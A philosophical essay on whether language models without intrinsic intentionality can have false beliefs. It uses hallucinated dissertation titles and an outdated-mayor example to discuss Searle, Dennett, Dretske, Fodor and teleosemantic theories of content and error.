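# Can a system without intrinsic intentionality have false beliefs? The philosophical status of AI error

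## What does it mean for a machine to be wrong?

Chatbots run on language models, neural networks trained to predict text, and they sometimes produce false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones. Engineers usually call these outputs hallucinations. Hallucinations raise the older philosophical question of whether the system is itself mistaken, as a person with a false belief is, or whether only the words it produces are false. The answer depends partly on intentionality, the property of being about something, which beliefs, sentences and maps share, and partly on what else a belief requires.

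In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three language models for the title of the dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the paper's first author. ChatGPT produced "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek produced "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Llama produced "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years are wrong (the dissertation dates from 2001). None of the models searched the web. OpenAI's companion post, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports that one widely used chatbot gave three different titles for the same dissertation, none of them correct. Kalai and colleagues also told DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew. On three attempts it output 3 July,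 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

The other case, the outdated answer, is an illustration rather than an experimental result, though many people who have used a chatbot without web access have probably seen something like it. Suppose a model's training text ends in the spring and a city elects a new mayor the following autumn. A user asks who the mayor is, then who runs city hall, then whether the former mayor has left office. Each time, the model answers as if the former mayor were still in office.

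Both cases need a more careful description before we can say whether either system has a false belief, because our intuitions about them are not arguments. We may be inclined to say that the model in the second case believes the former mayor is still in office, but hardly anyone would say that the other chatbot believed three incompatible titles one after another.

### Intentionality, and where it comes from

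Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define intentionality as aboutness. A belief about icebergs has it, but an iceberg does not. The term comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something and has no special connection to intending to act. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, explains that an intention is just one of the states that have aboutness, alongside beliefs and judgements. He also notes that a thing can have intentionality when its object does not exist. "Zeus" purports to name someone, though it names nobody. Likewise, the invented title "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" can purport to name a dissertation even if no such dissertation exists.

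The content of a belief or sentence is what it represents as being the case, so content determines what would make it true or false. Philosophers commonly distinguish three situations when explaining where content comes from.

Speaks gives the example of his own belief that the weather in South Bend, Indiana, is dreary. That belief is about South Bend, and on the usual view this does not depend on anyone reading or using it. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness *intrinsic* or *original* intentionality. A blue stripe on his map of South Bend is about the St. Joseph River only because people make and read maps in a certain way, so the map's intentionality is *derived*. Derived intentionality is still real, and if the stripe is in the wrong place, the map is wrong about the river.

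For the remaining kind the stock example is a thermostat. The American philosopher John Searle, in a passage that Murphy (2014) quotes, remarks that he says of his thermostat that it "perceives changes in the temperature". People also say that a thermostat wants the room warmer. They need not mean it literally, and a heating engineer could describe the device completely without saying it. This is *as-if* intentionality, which is only a manner of speaking. (The three-way division belongs to Searle's account of intentionality, and Jafarov (2019) discusses it under that head.)

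The same device can invite both derived and as-if descriptions, which often causes confusion. The number on a thermostat's display is about the room's temperature by design, much as the needle of Speaks's petrol gauge is about the petrol in the tank. This is derived intentionality, and the number can be false. Saying that the thermostat "wants" warmth is an as-if description, a figure of speech. So a machine's outputs can be meaningful even when talk of its beliefs is metaphorical, and their being meaningful does not show that the machine believes them.

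The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* summarises Searle as holding that the meaning of language rests on the more basic, biological intentionality of the mind or brain. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the implications with an encyclopedia. A printed encyclopedia has only derived intentionality. If all its data were put into a computer that answered typed questions, a naive user might suppose that somebody was in there, but the system would still be a tool, and its answers would be about things because of how people use them. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, went further and argued that running a program is never by itself enough for intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland are wary of this whole line of thought. They call the encyclopedia reasoning a persuasive theme that "is not really an argument", and on the approach they find most promising,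 even human mental states have no special, original sort of aboutness.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Unlike the automated encyclopedia, a chatbot has no entries written by people. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers build one. Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In *pretraining*, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to improve these predictions over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. As OpenAI points out, this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *post-training*, developers train it further on examples of good replies and on people's rankings of its outputs, which favour replies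 that are helpful, honest and harmless. To answer a question, the system picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots usually pick partly at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance, which is called *sampling*. After "To be or not to", the token "be" may have nearly all of the probability. After a request for an obscure dissertation title, the probability is presumably spread over many possible openings, so a second attempt can easily produce a different title. In the outdated answer, the former mayor's name presumably has most of the probability, however the question is worded.

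### Four things that "error" can mean

The simplest kind of error is a **false belief**. A woman who has spent the year abroad has a false belief if she still thinks the former mayor is in office. Her belief has content, she takes that content to be true, and it is false.

A sentence can be false even if nobody believes it. Suppose an encyclopedia author correctly writes that Napoleon died in 1821, but the date is misprinted as 1812. Neither the author nor the editor believes the printed date, and the printing press has no beliefs. The sentence is still false, because what it means in English doesn't match the facts. If someone then loaded this volume into Dennett and Haugeland's question-answering computer, the computer would give 1812 as the year of Napoleon's death every time, and with a good enough index it would do so however the user phrased the question. In that respect, its answer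 would look much like the outdated answer. A system can therefore give the same false answer consistently without anyone or anything believing it, which is one reason for caution about the mayor.

A machine can also be wrong because of a **malfunction**, as a stopped clock is. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) argued that the objection that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of error. *Errors of functioning* happen when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how it was designed to. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", which by definition cannot have them, and in that sense machines never make mistakes. Turing's crudest example of the second kind, *errors of conclusion*, is a machine that only types "0 = 1" over and over. His more serious example is a machine that draws general conclusions from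 past instances, as scientists do. He says we must expect this method to go wrong occasionally, and it will do so even when every part of the machine is working.

Turing adds that errors of conclusion can arise only "when some meaning is attached to the output signals". He does not say who attaches the meaning. If the people reading the typescript can do so, a machine commits an error of conclusion whenever it types something false in their language. Derived intentionality is enough for that, and the error is of the same type as the misprint. If the meaning has to be the machine's own, far fewer machines can make such errors. Turing does not need to choose, since he only wants to show that machines can be wrong in some sense beyond breaking down. His wording suggests the first, weaker reading. He writes that when a machine types a false proposition, "we say" that it has committed an error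 of conclusion, and he does not say that it believed the proposition.

By Turing's standard, the invented title is not obviously an error of functioning, since no circuit failed. Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing, not to defective machinery. Still, "otherwise than its designers meant" is hard to apply to a system that went through two stages of training with different aims. If the model is meant to produce likely text, it worked as intended when it produced a likely-looking title. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, however, it is better to indicate uncertainty than to give confident information that may be incorrect, so the answer is a failure even though nothing broke. Millière and Buckner argue that a model's having learned by predicting tokens does not show that it only predicts tokens. We therefore can't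 tell from the training objective alone what counts as a malfunction.

That leaves the **ungrounded output**, a reply with no basis. People often mean this when they say that a chatbot "made something up". The word "ungrounded" covers at least three different complaints.

### Ungrounded in which sense?

An output is *semantically ungrounded* if nothing connects its words to the world in a way that gives them a meaning or a referent. If a chatbot's replies were ungrounded, they would be neither true nor false, so none of them would be errors. Some might still look like errors, as a scratch on a page might look like a misspelled word.

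The usual complaint about the invented title is that it lacks support. Anyone who reads English can understand the reply that Kalai wrote "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" at MIT in 2007 and can tell what would make it true. A library catalogue would show that it is false. As far as anyone can tell from the outside, the model had no record of the title and produced something that resembled one. An output like this, which is meaningful but not based on any evidence or stored information that supports it, is *evidentially ungrounded*. If the readers' English is enough to give the words their meaning, the invented title is semantically grounded but evidentially ungrounded. That condition is disputed. Someone who thinks that a chatbot's words must get their reference from the chatbot's own interactions with the world could hold that the reply is ungrounded in both senses.

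An output is *source-ungrounded* when the document or input that the system was told to rely on does not support it. The original case had no such document, so the term doesn't apply there. It would apply if a user pasted in the title page of the dissertation, asked for the title, and still got one of the invented ones. Kalai and colleagues give a real example in which the prompt itself is the source. They asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". There is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. (AI researchers call errors that contradict the prompt "intrinsic" hallucinations, a term unrelated to intrinsic intentionality.) The source can also conflict with the evidence. Suppose the user pastes in a CV that gets the title wrong, and the model ignores it and outputs the correct title, which it had retained from training. That answer is source-ungrounded, but it is true and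 evidentially well supported.

More generally, an answer can be true without being grounded. OpenAI observes that a model which guesses "September 10" for a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If it guesses for 365 strangers, it will be right about once on average, and that correct guess will be no better grounded than the wrong ones. Accuracy scores count a lucky guess the same as a remembered fact. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and got 24% right, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and got 22% right. Some of o4-mini's slightly higher score is probably luck.

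The outdated answer is false, but it is grounded in years of news reports that were correct when they appeared. This is a problem for an argument by Kalai and colleagues. They treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and mention that a common alternative defines them as outputs not grounded in the training data or prompt. They argue that their result covers both definitions, because a factual error cannot be grounded in factually correct training data. That holds if facts don't change, but a report that was true in March can ground an answer that is false in December. The outdated answer is therefore a hallucination under the first definition but not the alternative, and the reverse is true of the lucky birthday, which is correct but ungrounded.

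The invented title is false and evidentially ungrounded, and the outdated answer is false but grounded. This does not establish that either is a false belief. That depends partly on whether a belief must have a meaning that the system does not borrow from its builders or readers. If it must, we need to know whether a trained network could have such a meaning, and what would make one of its physical states wrong and not merely different from what somebody wanted. It is also unsettled whether the sentences on the screen have meaning by themselves or only through their readers. Belief must also take more than representation, since a map can misrepresent a river without believing anything about it. How to describe the case of the mayor depends on what else belief takes, and on whether a model's behaviour or internal workings could reveal it. Whether to call the invented title a "hallucination",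 a "guess" or something else depends on many of the same points.

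## Why would lacking intrinsic intentionality rule out false belief?

Arguments that machines cannot have false beliefs are usually arguments that they cannot have beliefs at all. We can put together the best-known one from Searle's work, in five steps:

1. A belief has its content intrinsically.
2. Running a program does not give a system states with intrinsic content.
3. So a system that only runs a program has no beliefs.
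4. A false belief is a belief.
5. So a system that only runs a program has no false beliefs.

Step 4 may seem obvious, but people sometimes talk as if it were easier for a machine to be wrong than to know something. If the argument is sound, being wrong is just as hard, because a mistaken belief has to be about something in the same way that a correct one does.

Searle claims that running a program is never enough by itself for belief, which leaves room for a system that runs a program and has beliefs for some other reason. He thinks people are such systems, since in a loose sense we run any number of programs, and we can think. To conclude that a chatbot has no beliefs, we also need the premise that nothing else about it (its chips, its training or its dealings with users) supplies intrinsic content. Searle clearly thought this about the computers of his day, but most of his arguments are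 about programs.

### Why belief might need intrinsic content

Searle defends this mainly by pointing to what he thinks follows from denying it. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. A real belief, he says, has propositional content and a "direction of fit" (it is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it). It can also be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational. He also argues that whether something has a mind cannot depend on the observer. If it did, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

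It does seem right that we don't decide whether the woman who spent the year abroad believes the former mayor is in office. But the content of a belief might still depend on a history of learning or natural selection. In the same way, observers don't decide whether a mark is a scar, but it is a scar only because of a past injury. So "intrinsic" can mean either *not up to interpreters* or *not derived from anything else*. The point about hurricanes supports only the claim that belief is intrinsic in the first sense.

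### The Chinese room

Searle relies on a thought experiment for the claim about programs. His target was programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. These programs could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says whether he did.

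Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a story and some questions in Chinese, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either. As he puts it, the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the narrow conclusion that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language without producing real understanding.

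Searle says his argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's programs. Nobody writes a language model's rules by hand, but a patient enough person could do its arithmetic on paper, so the Chinese room could also produce the outdated answer. Suppose Searle works through a model's calculations and passes out a Chinese sentence that means the former mayor is still in office. That morning, he read in an English newspaper that someone else had won the election. The Chinese sentence is false, but he doesn't believe it or even know that it is about a mayor.

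According to what Searle calls the systems reply, he is only part of a larger system, which includes the rules and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. If so, perhaps the whole system has the false belief about the mayor. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The system would then be part of him, and since he doesn't understand Chinese, it couldn't either. This inference isn't valid in general (a woman doesn't weigh 300 grams, but her heart may). He argues more convincingly that the only reason to think some subsystem in him understands Chinese is its good answers, and he disputes that good answers are enough. This seems to me roughly a draw, because the thought experiment doesn't prove that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and the systems reply gives no independent evidence that something does.

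Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot, with a camera and motors to connect the symbols to things. Searle says that he could do this computer's job too, without knowing that some of his symbols came from a camera. Another proposal, closer to neural networks, is a program that simulates the firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man operating water pipes whose connections correspond to synapses, and says neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything. He argues that, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, a simulated brain copies the formal pattern of brain activity without its causal powers.

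But simulating some things does produce the real thing. A simulated adding machine still gives correct sums, and Searle grants that his own adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality". The rainstorm comparison therefore helps only if we already think belief is more like rain than like addition.

Searle's Chinese room argument holds that syntax is not enough for semantics. As the philosopher Ronald Endicott points out, *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) goes further and denies that a physical system has even a syntax unless an observer interprets it as having one. If that is right, the chips in a data centre aren't processing symbols until someone treats their electrical states as symbols. The five-step argument doesn't depend on this more contentious claim.

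### Consciousness as the source of content

If programs can't supply intrinsic content, something else must supply it in people. In 1980 Searle argued that the brain's causal powers do. He compared intentionality to lactation and photosynthesis, and allowed that Martians might have it even if their brains were made of different material. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied believing that a computer would lack consciousness because it was made of transistors rather than neurons. He held that any system that causes consciousness must have the relevant causal powers, and that the brain processes responsible were still largely unknown.

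This makes it harder to rule out belief in a particular machine. If nobody knows which causal powers matter, nobody can be sure the machine lacks them, although that is hardly a reason to think it has them. Searle nevertheless wrote that superintelligent computers have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*).

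By 1992 Searle had tied intentionality to consciousness. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, quotes his Connection Principle: "all unconscious intentional states are in principle accessible to consciousness". On this view, the woman who has been abroad still believes while she is asleep that the former mayor is in office, because the belief could become conscious. A state that could never become conscious isn't really about anything, according to Searle, because we always think of things under some aspect (as the mayor, say, and not as the man at number 12), and only states that are or could be conscious can present things in this way. If he is right and language models cannot be conscious, they cannot have beliefs, even if the Chinese room argument fails.

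Dennett does not see why a description couldn't be unconscious, and Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything else that would distinguish original intentionality from the ersatz kind. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether the deeply unconscious rules and representations they study count as mental. He may be right about them, but the question matters to anyone who wants to know whether a machine has beliefs.

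Searle's view is also hard to apply in practice. He thinks a system is either conscious or not, and he says he has no idea whether fleas or snails are. Dennett imagines neurophysiologists who find one state in a spider that seems to represent a fly's location and another that seems to represent the best route to it. For Searle, whether these states represent anything depends on whether the spider is conscious, and it is hard to see how the neurophysiologists could find out.

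One of Searle's thought experiments, which Dennett quotes, has the same problem. Doctors replace a patient's failing brain with silicon chips, bit by bit. In one version, his conscious life continues as before, which Searle finds empirically absurd but logically possible. In another, the patient goes blind and hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." The sentence is false and the patient doesn't believe it, yet the doctors can't tell the two versions apart. Dennett objects that the chips may have produced a new consciousness that is not the patient, in which case the speech would belong to that consciousness. He says Searle has left us no way to investigate this.

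Other philosophers link intentionality to consciousness without adopting Searle's claims about biology. On the *phenomenal intentionality* view, all original content comes from experience, or what it is like to be in a state. When a tomato looks red and round to you, your experience presents something as red and round without anyone having to interpret it. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that a brain in a vat with experiences exactly like yours would share much of the content of your thoughts, although its connections with the world would be quite different. If they are right, at least some content depends on experience alone.

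One difficulty is that most of our beliefs aren't in our experience at any given moment. Uriah Kriegel's solution is that an unconscious state has a content if an ideal interpreter, whose own intentionality comes from experience, would be disposed to ascribe it. Angela Mendelovici holds that people have such contents in a derived sense, because they are disposed to ascribe them to themselves. If either is right, the sleeping woman's false belief about the mayor has derived content. That content still ultimately comes from experience, but the experience doesn't have to be in the state itself. For Kriegel, it apparently doesn't even have to be in the same system, since the interpreter supplies it, so some machines might have derived content too. Mendelovici's account seems less permissive, because a system with no experiences could hardly ascribe contents to itself in the way she has in mind.

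### A falsehood without a believer

Searle can still count a machine's output as false, like the misprinted date of Napoleon's death, because he holds that there is "nothing metaphorical or as-if about saying that certain sentences mean certain things" (quoted in Murphy).

The argument therefore implies that the model has no beliefs, but its sentences can still be false. If Searle is right, perhaps nobody has ever believed the invented title, except any reader who was fooled by it. But his argument doesn't help us distinguish the invented title from the outdated answer. On his account, both are false sentences with no belief behind them, even though the model changes the title from attempt to attempt and keeps repeating the outdated answer. Someone who accepts the argument still needs a way to describe that difference, and can use the word "belief" for it only as a metaphor.

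### Dennett's survival machine

Daniel Dennett, who debated this with Searle for many years, thinks the argument starts from the false premise that our own beliefs have their content intrinsically.

Suppose you want to hibernate until 2401 to see the twenty-fifth century. Your capsule has to stay powered and safe for about four hundred years. A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody wanted to build a freeway through it, so you build a giant robot and put the capsule inside. Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, avoid danger and work out when to cooperate with other people's robots, which may be competing with it for fuel. It will form goals you never thought of, and another robot might even persuade it to do something that gets you killed.

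The view Dennett attacks holds that a robot built to protect you has no intentionality of its own because it is an artefact. If it heads for a lake that dried up a century ago, this is a mistake only relative to your purposes. In response, Dennett borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that our bodies are survival machines for our genes. If the robot's content is derived because the robot exists to protect you, ours is derived because we exist to protect our genes. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, quotes Dennett's conclusion that our intentionality is real but "derived from the intentionality of natural selection". Dennett says a shopping list in your head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. He infers that derived content is enough for false beliefs, not that people have none.

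I find this convincing as a demand for consistency. If serving someone else's purposes makes content derived, it is hard to see why that would apply to the robot and not to us. But we could also be consistent by denying that serving someone else's purposes makes content derived, and then the robot might have intrinsic content too.

Searle also probably never relied on the robot's being an artefact, since he says that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated the relevant causes in the brain. He would presumably want to know more about how the robot works inside before deciding whether it had a false belief about the lake. Dennett's story works better against philosophers who think that artefacts have only derived intentionality because they are artefacts.

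### Can natural selection lend us content?

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), find four claims in Dennett's essay "The Myth of Original Intentionality": that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that there is no original intentionality at all. Adams and Aizawa argue that Dennett fails to establish any of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims also fit together badly, because if there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality, it can't be informative to say that humans have only the derived kind.

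Derived content has to come from somewhere. The people who make and read maps have intentions, but natural selection and genes have none. Dennett himself admits that the intentionality of genes is "surely a paradigm case of mere as if intentionality", in a passage that Adams and Aizawa quote. Adams and Aizawa add that even if we are born with some knowledge, our genes don't use it as a representation, the way a shopper uses her list. If language came first and thoughts got their content from it, language would have non-derived content, and Dennett's claim that nothing has it would still be false.

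Dennett's answer is that natural selection can favour a trait for a reason without representing the reason. Hearts spread because they pump blood and not because of the sound they make. This may well be how there came to be creatures with beliefs. But it is a different relation from the one between a map and its readers, because nobody has to use or interpret us for our thoughts to be about things. If "intrinsic" means *not up to interpreters*, our content could have this history and still be intrinsic. Dennett would have explained where our intentionality came from without showing that we borrowed it. (He also thinks that evolution leaves some facts about meaning unsettled, which he illustrates with a coin detector.)

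Searle would not accept even this limited appeal to evolutionary function. Dennett quotes him as saying that, in addition to its causal relations, "the heart does not have any functions". In his view, we merely attach importance to some of its effects. So Searle can't say that a state in someone's head is about a predator because evolution gave it the function of detecting predators. He has to rely entirely on consciousness, or something like it, to explain why the state is about a predator.

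Nanay extends the comparison between programmers and natural selection by arguing that when we call a computer's intentionality derived, we mean that its programmer's work is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. A partial explanation isn't enough. He gives the example of his shirt, which is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, though nobody would call its colour derived.

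Philosophers disagree about whether natural selection explains an organism's traits even partially. Elliott Sober holds that selection only eliminates. If an animal has a useful trait that first appeared in her mother, mutation and inheritance explain why she has it, and it makes no difference that her uncle lacked the trait and died. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain such traits when it accumulates over generations. Even if she is right, Nanay argues, Dennett's account is circular. To say that your heart is for pumping blood because evolution selected earlier hearts for this, we need to know what makes them all hearts. It can't be their shape, because a malformed heart is still a heart. It can't be shared ancestry either, since an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg have a common origin but are different kinds of limb. The natural answer is that hearts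 share a function, but function is what we were trying to explain.

Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a way that ours is not. I am less sure about his claim that the programmer's work is enough to make it derived, at least for a language model. Its developers chose the training method and much of the text, but none of them decided which pattern of activity would be about the mayor. Nanay notes that some AI systems acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines, and that this makes it more promising to deny that machine intentionality is derived. He also says that his argument doesn't show that computers can't think.

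### Two questions and four combinations

Whether anything has intrinsic intentionality is a separate question from whether a state must have it to be a belief. In *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary (2010) reports that Adams and Aizawa concede that derived and underived representations differ only in how they get their content, not in the content itself. He concludes that the distinction isn't important for cognition.

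If so, perhaps a belief can have borrowed content. This doesn't follow automatically, because what some things are depends on their origins. For example, a perfect forgery of someone's signature isn't their signature. But anyone who says that beliefs must have intrinsic content should explain why beliefs are like signatures in this respect.

The two questions have four combinations of answers, with different consequences for machines:

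| | Belief needs intrinsic intentionality | Belief does not need intrinsic intentionality |
|---|---|---|
| **Something has intrinsic intentionality** | A machine can have false beliefs only if it has intrinsic intentionality | A machine can have false beliefs with derived content, if it meets the other conditions for belief |
| **Nothing has intrinsic intentionality** | Neither machines nor people have beliefs, so neither have false ones | Machines and people can both have false beliefs with derived content, if they meet the other conditions |

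Dennett belongs at the bottom right. For him, a system meets the other conditions if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well. The top right could go to someone who thinks that experience has intrinsic content but agrees with Menary that cognition doesn't require it. Kriegel's account of unconscious beliefs is close to this view.

Few people hold the position in the bottom left, because it implies that the woman who has been abroad isn't mistaken about the mayor either. Still, *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* argues for taking seriously the flat denial that we have thoughts about things. Someone who accepts that denial and thinks that beliefs must be about things has to accept that nobody has beliefs.

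Searle's view is at the top left. Even on his view, a machine could have false beliefs if some of its states were intrinsically about the world. His verdict on a chatbot therefore depends on the claim that neither its hardware nor its training has given it such states.

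## How can a physical state be false, and can training make one so?

To tell whether training could make a chatbot's states intrinsically about the world, we first need an account of how any physical state, in a brain or a chip, could be about the world, and especially how it could be wrong. We can describe the physics of a neuron's firing or a chip's voltage completely without mentioning mistakes.

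Many philosophers start with causes when they explain what a state is about. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. Similarly, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) explains that some neurons in the visual system carry information about edges because edges in front of us make them fire. But if a state were about whatever causes it, it would be right every time it occurred, since every state has some cause. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this rules the view out, because nothing counts as a representation unless it can get things wrong.

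### Doorbells, frogs and the disjunction problem

The American philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the difficulty with a doorbell. A ring indicates that someone is pressing the button as long as the wiring works. But if a short circuit rings the bell, the ring indicates at most a fault in the wiring, whatever the designers intended it to indicate. Dretske calls what a signal actually indicates its *natural meaning*, and natural meaning can't be false.

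We would still call a doorbell's ring a false alarm if nobody was at the door. Dretske explains this with *functional meaning*, which is what a signal has the function of indicating. The bell's function is to indicate that someone is pressing the button, so a ring without a visitor is false in this sense. But the bell has that function only because people installed it for that purpose. If they had wanted a short-circuit alarm, the same ring would have been correct. Dretske considers such functions "tainted" by the purposes of the people who assign them. Because these functions can't explain how those people's own thoughts come to be true or false, he looks for natural functions, which don't depend on anybody's purposes.

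Some physical states in a frog seem to be false. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past, and it will swallow a lead pellet if someone tosses one. If the signal from its eye means that a fly is coming, the signal is false when the thing coming is a pellet. But pellets set off the signal just as flies do, so we could say that it means *fly or pellet*, which would make it true. We could also say that it means only that a dark patch is moving across the retina, which is true as well, and attribute the mistake to a later stage of the frog's brain. If we include everything that sets off the signal in its meaning, the signal can never be false.

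Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction is an "or" statement). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains it with a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog, but also sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. The causes alone don't determine whether the state means *dog* or *dog, or horse in poor light*. They don't even determine whether it is about the dog or the light reaching the eye, since both belong to the same causal chain.

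The outdated answer raises the same problem. Suppose some pattern of activity in the model leads it to name the former mayor. If the pattern means that this person is in office, it is false. But the pattern came from many news reports, so perhaps it means that texts written before the spring call this person the mayor, which remains true whoever is elected. Anyone who thinks the model is wrong about the mayor needs a reason to think the pattern is about the mayor rather than the texts.

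Fodor tried to solve the problem by looking at how a state's causes depend on each other. If someone mistakes a cow for a horse, the cow causes them to say "horse". Cows can have this effect only because horses do too, but horses would still have it even if nobody ever mistook a cow for one. So the word means *horse*, and applying it to a cow is an error. Dennett objects that this doesn't rule out "horse" meaning *horse or other animal that looks like one*.

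Fodor's test also seems to give the wrong result for the mayor. The mayor affects the model only through texts, which would have the same effect even if they were all wrong about who the mayor was. That suggests the pattern is about the texts. But the woman who spent the year abroad may also know about the mayor only from newspapers, and her belief isn't about newspapers.

### A coin detector in Panama

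Dennett thinks we can't identify a mistake until we know what a thing is for. His example is the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. When someone puts in a US quarter, the detector enters a state Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain metal slugs also put the detector into Q, by the same physical laws as a quarter does, and it sometimes rejects real quarters. It is a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector only because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

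Suppose someone ships the detector to Panama and installs it in a machine that takes quarter-balboas. Dennett had learned from a coin dealer that ordinary vending machines can't tell the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same metal stock. In Panama a US quarter is a slug, so the detector makes a mistake if it accepts one. In the United States, accepting the quarter would have been correct, and accepting a quarter-balboa would have been the mistake. What counts as an error has changed, although the detector works exactly as it did before.

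Dennett then asks whether the detector, after ten years of work in the United States, correctly detects its first quarter-balboa or mistakes it for a US quarter. He thinks the answer depends on why the detector is in Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it would detect quarter-balboas, it is right the first time. If it arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, although its later responses will mean something once somebody notices that it is useful and adopts it. Examining the device wouldn't settle the question, because a detector built to order for the Panamanian government could be physically identical.

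Error therefore depends on a function, and the detector's function depends on facts outside it. Saul Kripke makes a related point about malfunctions in his book on Wittgenstein. A calculator that displays 5 when someone enters 68 + 57 is broken if it was designed to add, but it is working perfectly if it was designed to follow a rule that agrees with addition for small numbers and gives 5 for larger ones. Watching the calculator for longer won't settle the matter, because whatever it does next will fit some rule. Whether it malfunctions, Kripke writes, "is not a property of the machine itself as a physical object" but depends on the program that the designer had in mind.

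We can ask a calculator's designer what it should do. A language model's developers choose a training procedure, but nobody writes down what the network should compute when a user asks about Adam Kalai's dissertation. OpenAI's published rules for its models describe what the company wants from an answer, but not what any pattern of activity inside the network stands for.

Dennett's opponents mostly accept his account of the coin detector, because they think artefacts have only derived intentionality. They disagree when he extends it to people. Suppose Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. We then move him to a planet of "schmorses", which look like horses but are a different species, and show him one. Does he falsely believe that he sees a horse, or correctly believe that he sees a schmorse? Fodor, Searle, Dretske and Kripke all hold that what someone's mental state means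 is a matter of fact, even if nobody can find it out. Dennett thinks that when two accounts of a thing's function are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is correct, so there may be no fact about what Jones's state means.

### Functions that nobody assigned

Even if error needs a function, the function needn't come from an owner. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that evolution can supply one. Theories that explain content through functions of this kind are called *teleosemantic*. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Beavers still do this because tail slaps got other beavers under water when there was danger. If a falling branch startles a beaver into slapping its tail when there is no danger, the slap is false, even though the branch caused it. On Millikan's approach, a signal's content depends on how its users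 benefit from it, and not only on what sets it off.

This approach gives a reason to exclude pellets from what the frog's signal represents. The signal from the eye helped the frog's ancestors survive because it often led them to food. Pellets didn't feed them, so the signal isn't for detecting pellets, and a frog that snaps at one has made a mistake.

It is less clear whether the signal means *fly*, *food* or *small edible insect*. Dennett discusses a similar uncertainty about a mechanism that many animals, including fish and people, use to detect vertically symmetrical patterns. Before there were church fronts and suspension bridges, the main thing with this kind of symmetry was another animal facing you, so the detector's purpose is roughly to warn you that another animal is looking at you. Dennett doesn't think there is an exact evolutionary answer to whether it is for detecting only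 predators or also rivals and mates.

A state can also have a function that it often fails to perform. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey may frequently react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them much less harm than a missed predator. So a chatbot that produces many falsehoods may still have the function of producing truths.

Dretske relied on learning instead. Through repeated exposure to its surroundings, an animal can come to use an internal state to guide its behaviour because of what the state indicates. He held that this gives the state a definite function of its own. He agreed with Searle that the computers of the time lacked something essential to thought. But when Dennett asked him about the survival machine, the robot that protects its hibernating owner, Dretske conceded in a letter that people could "create an artifact that acquired original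 intentionality". He denied only that the artifact could have it from the moment of its creation.

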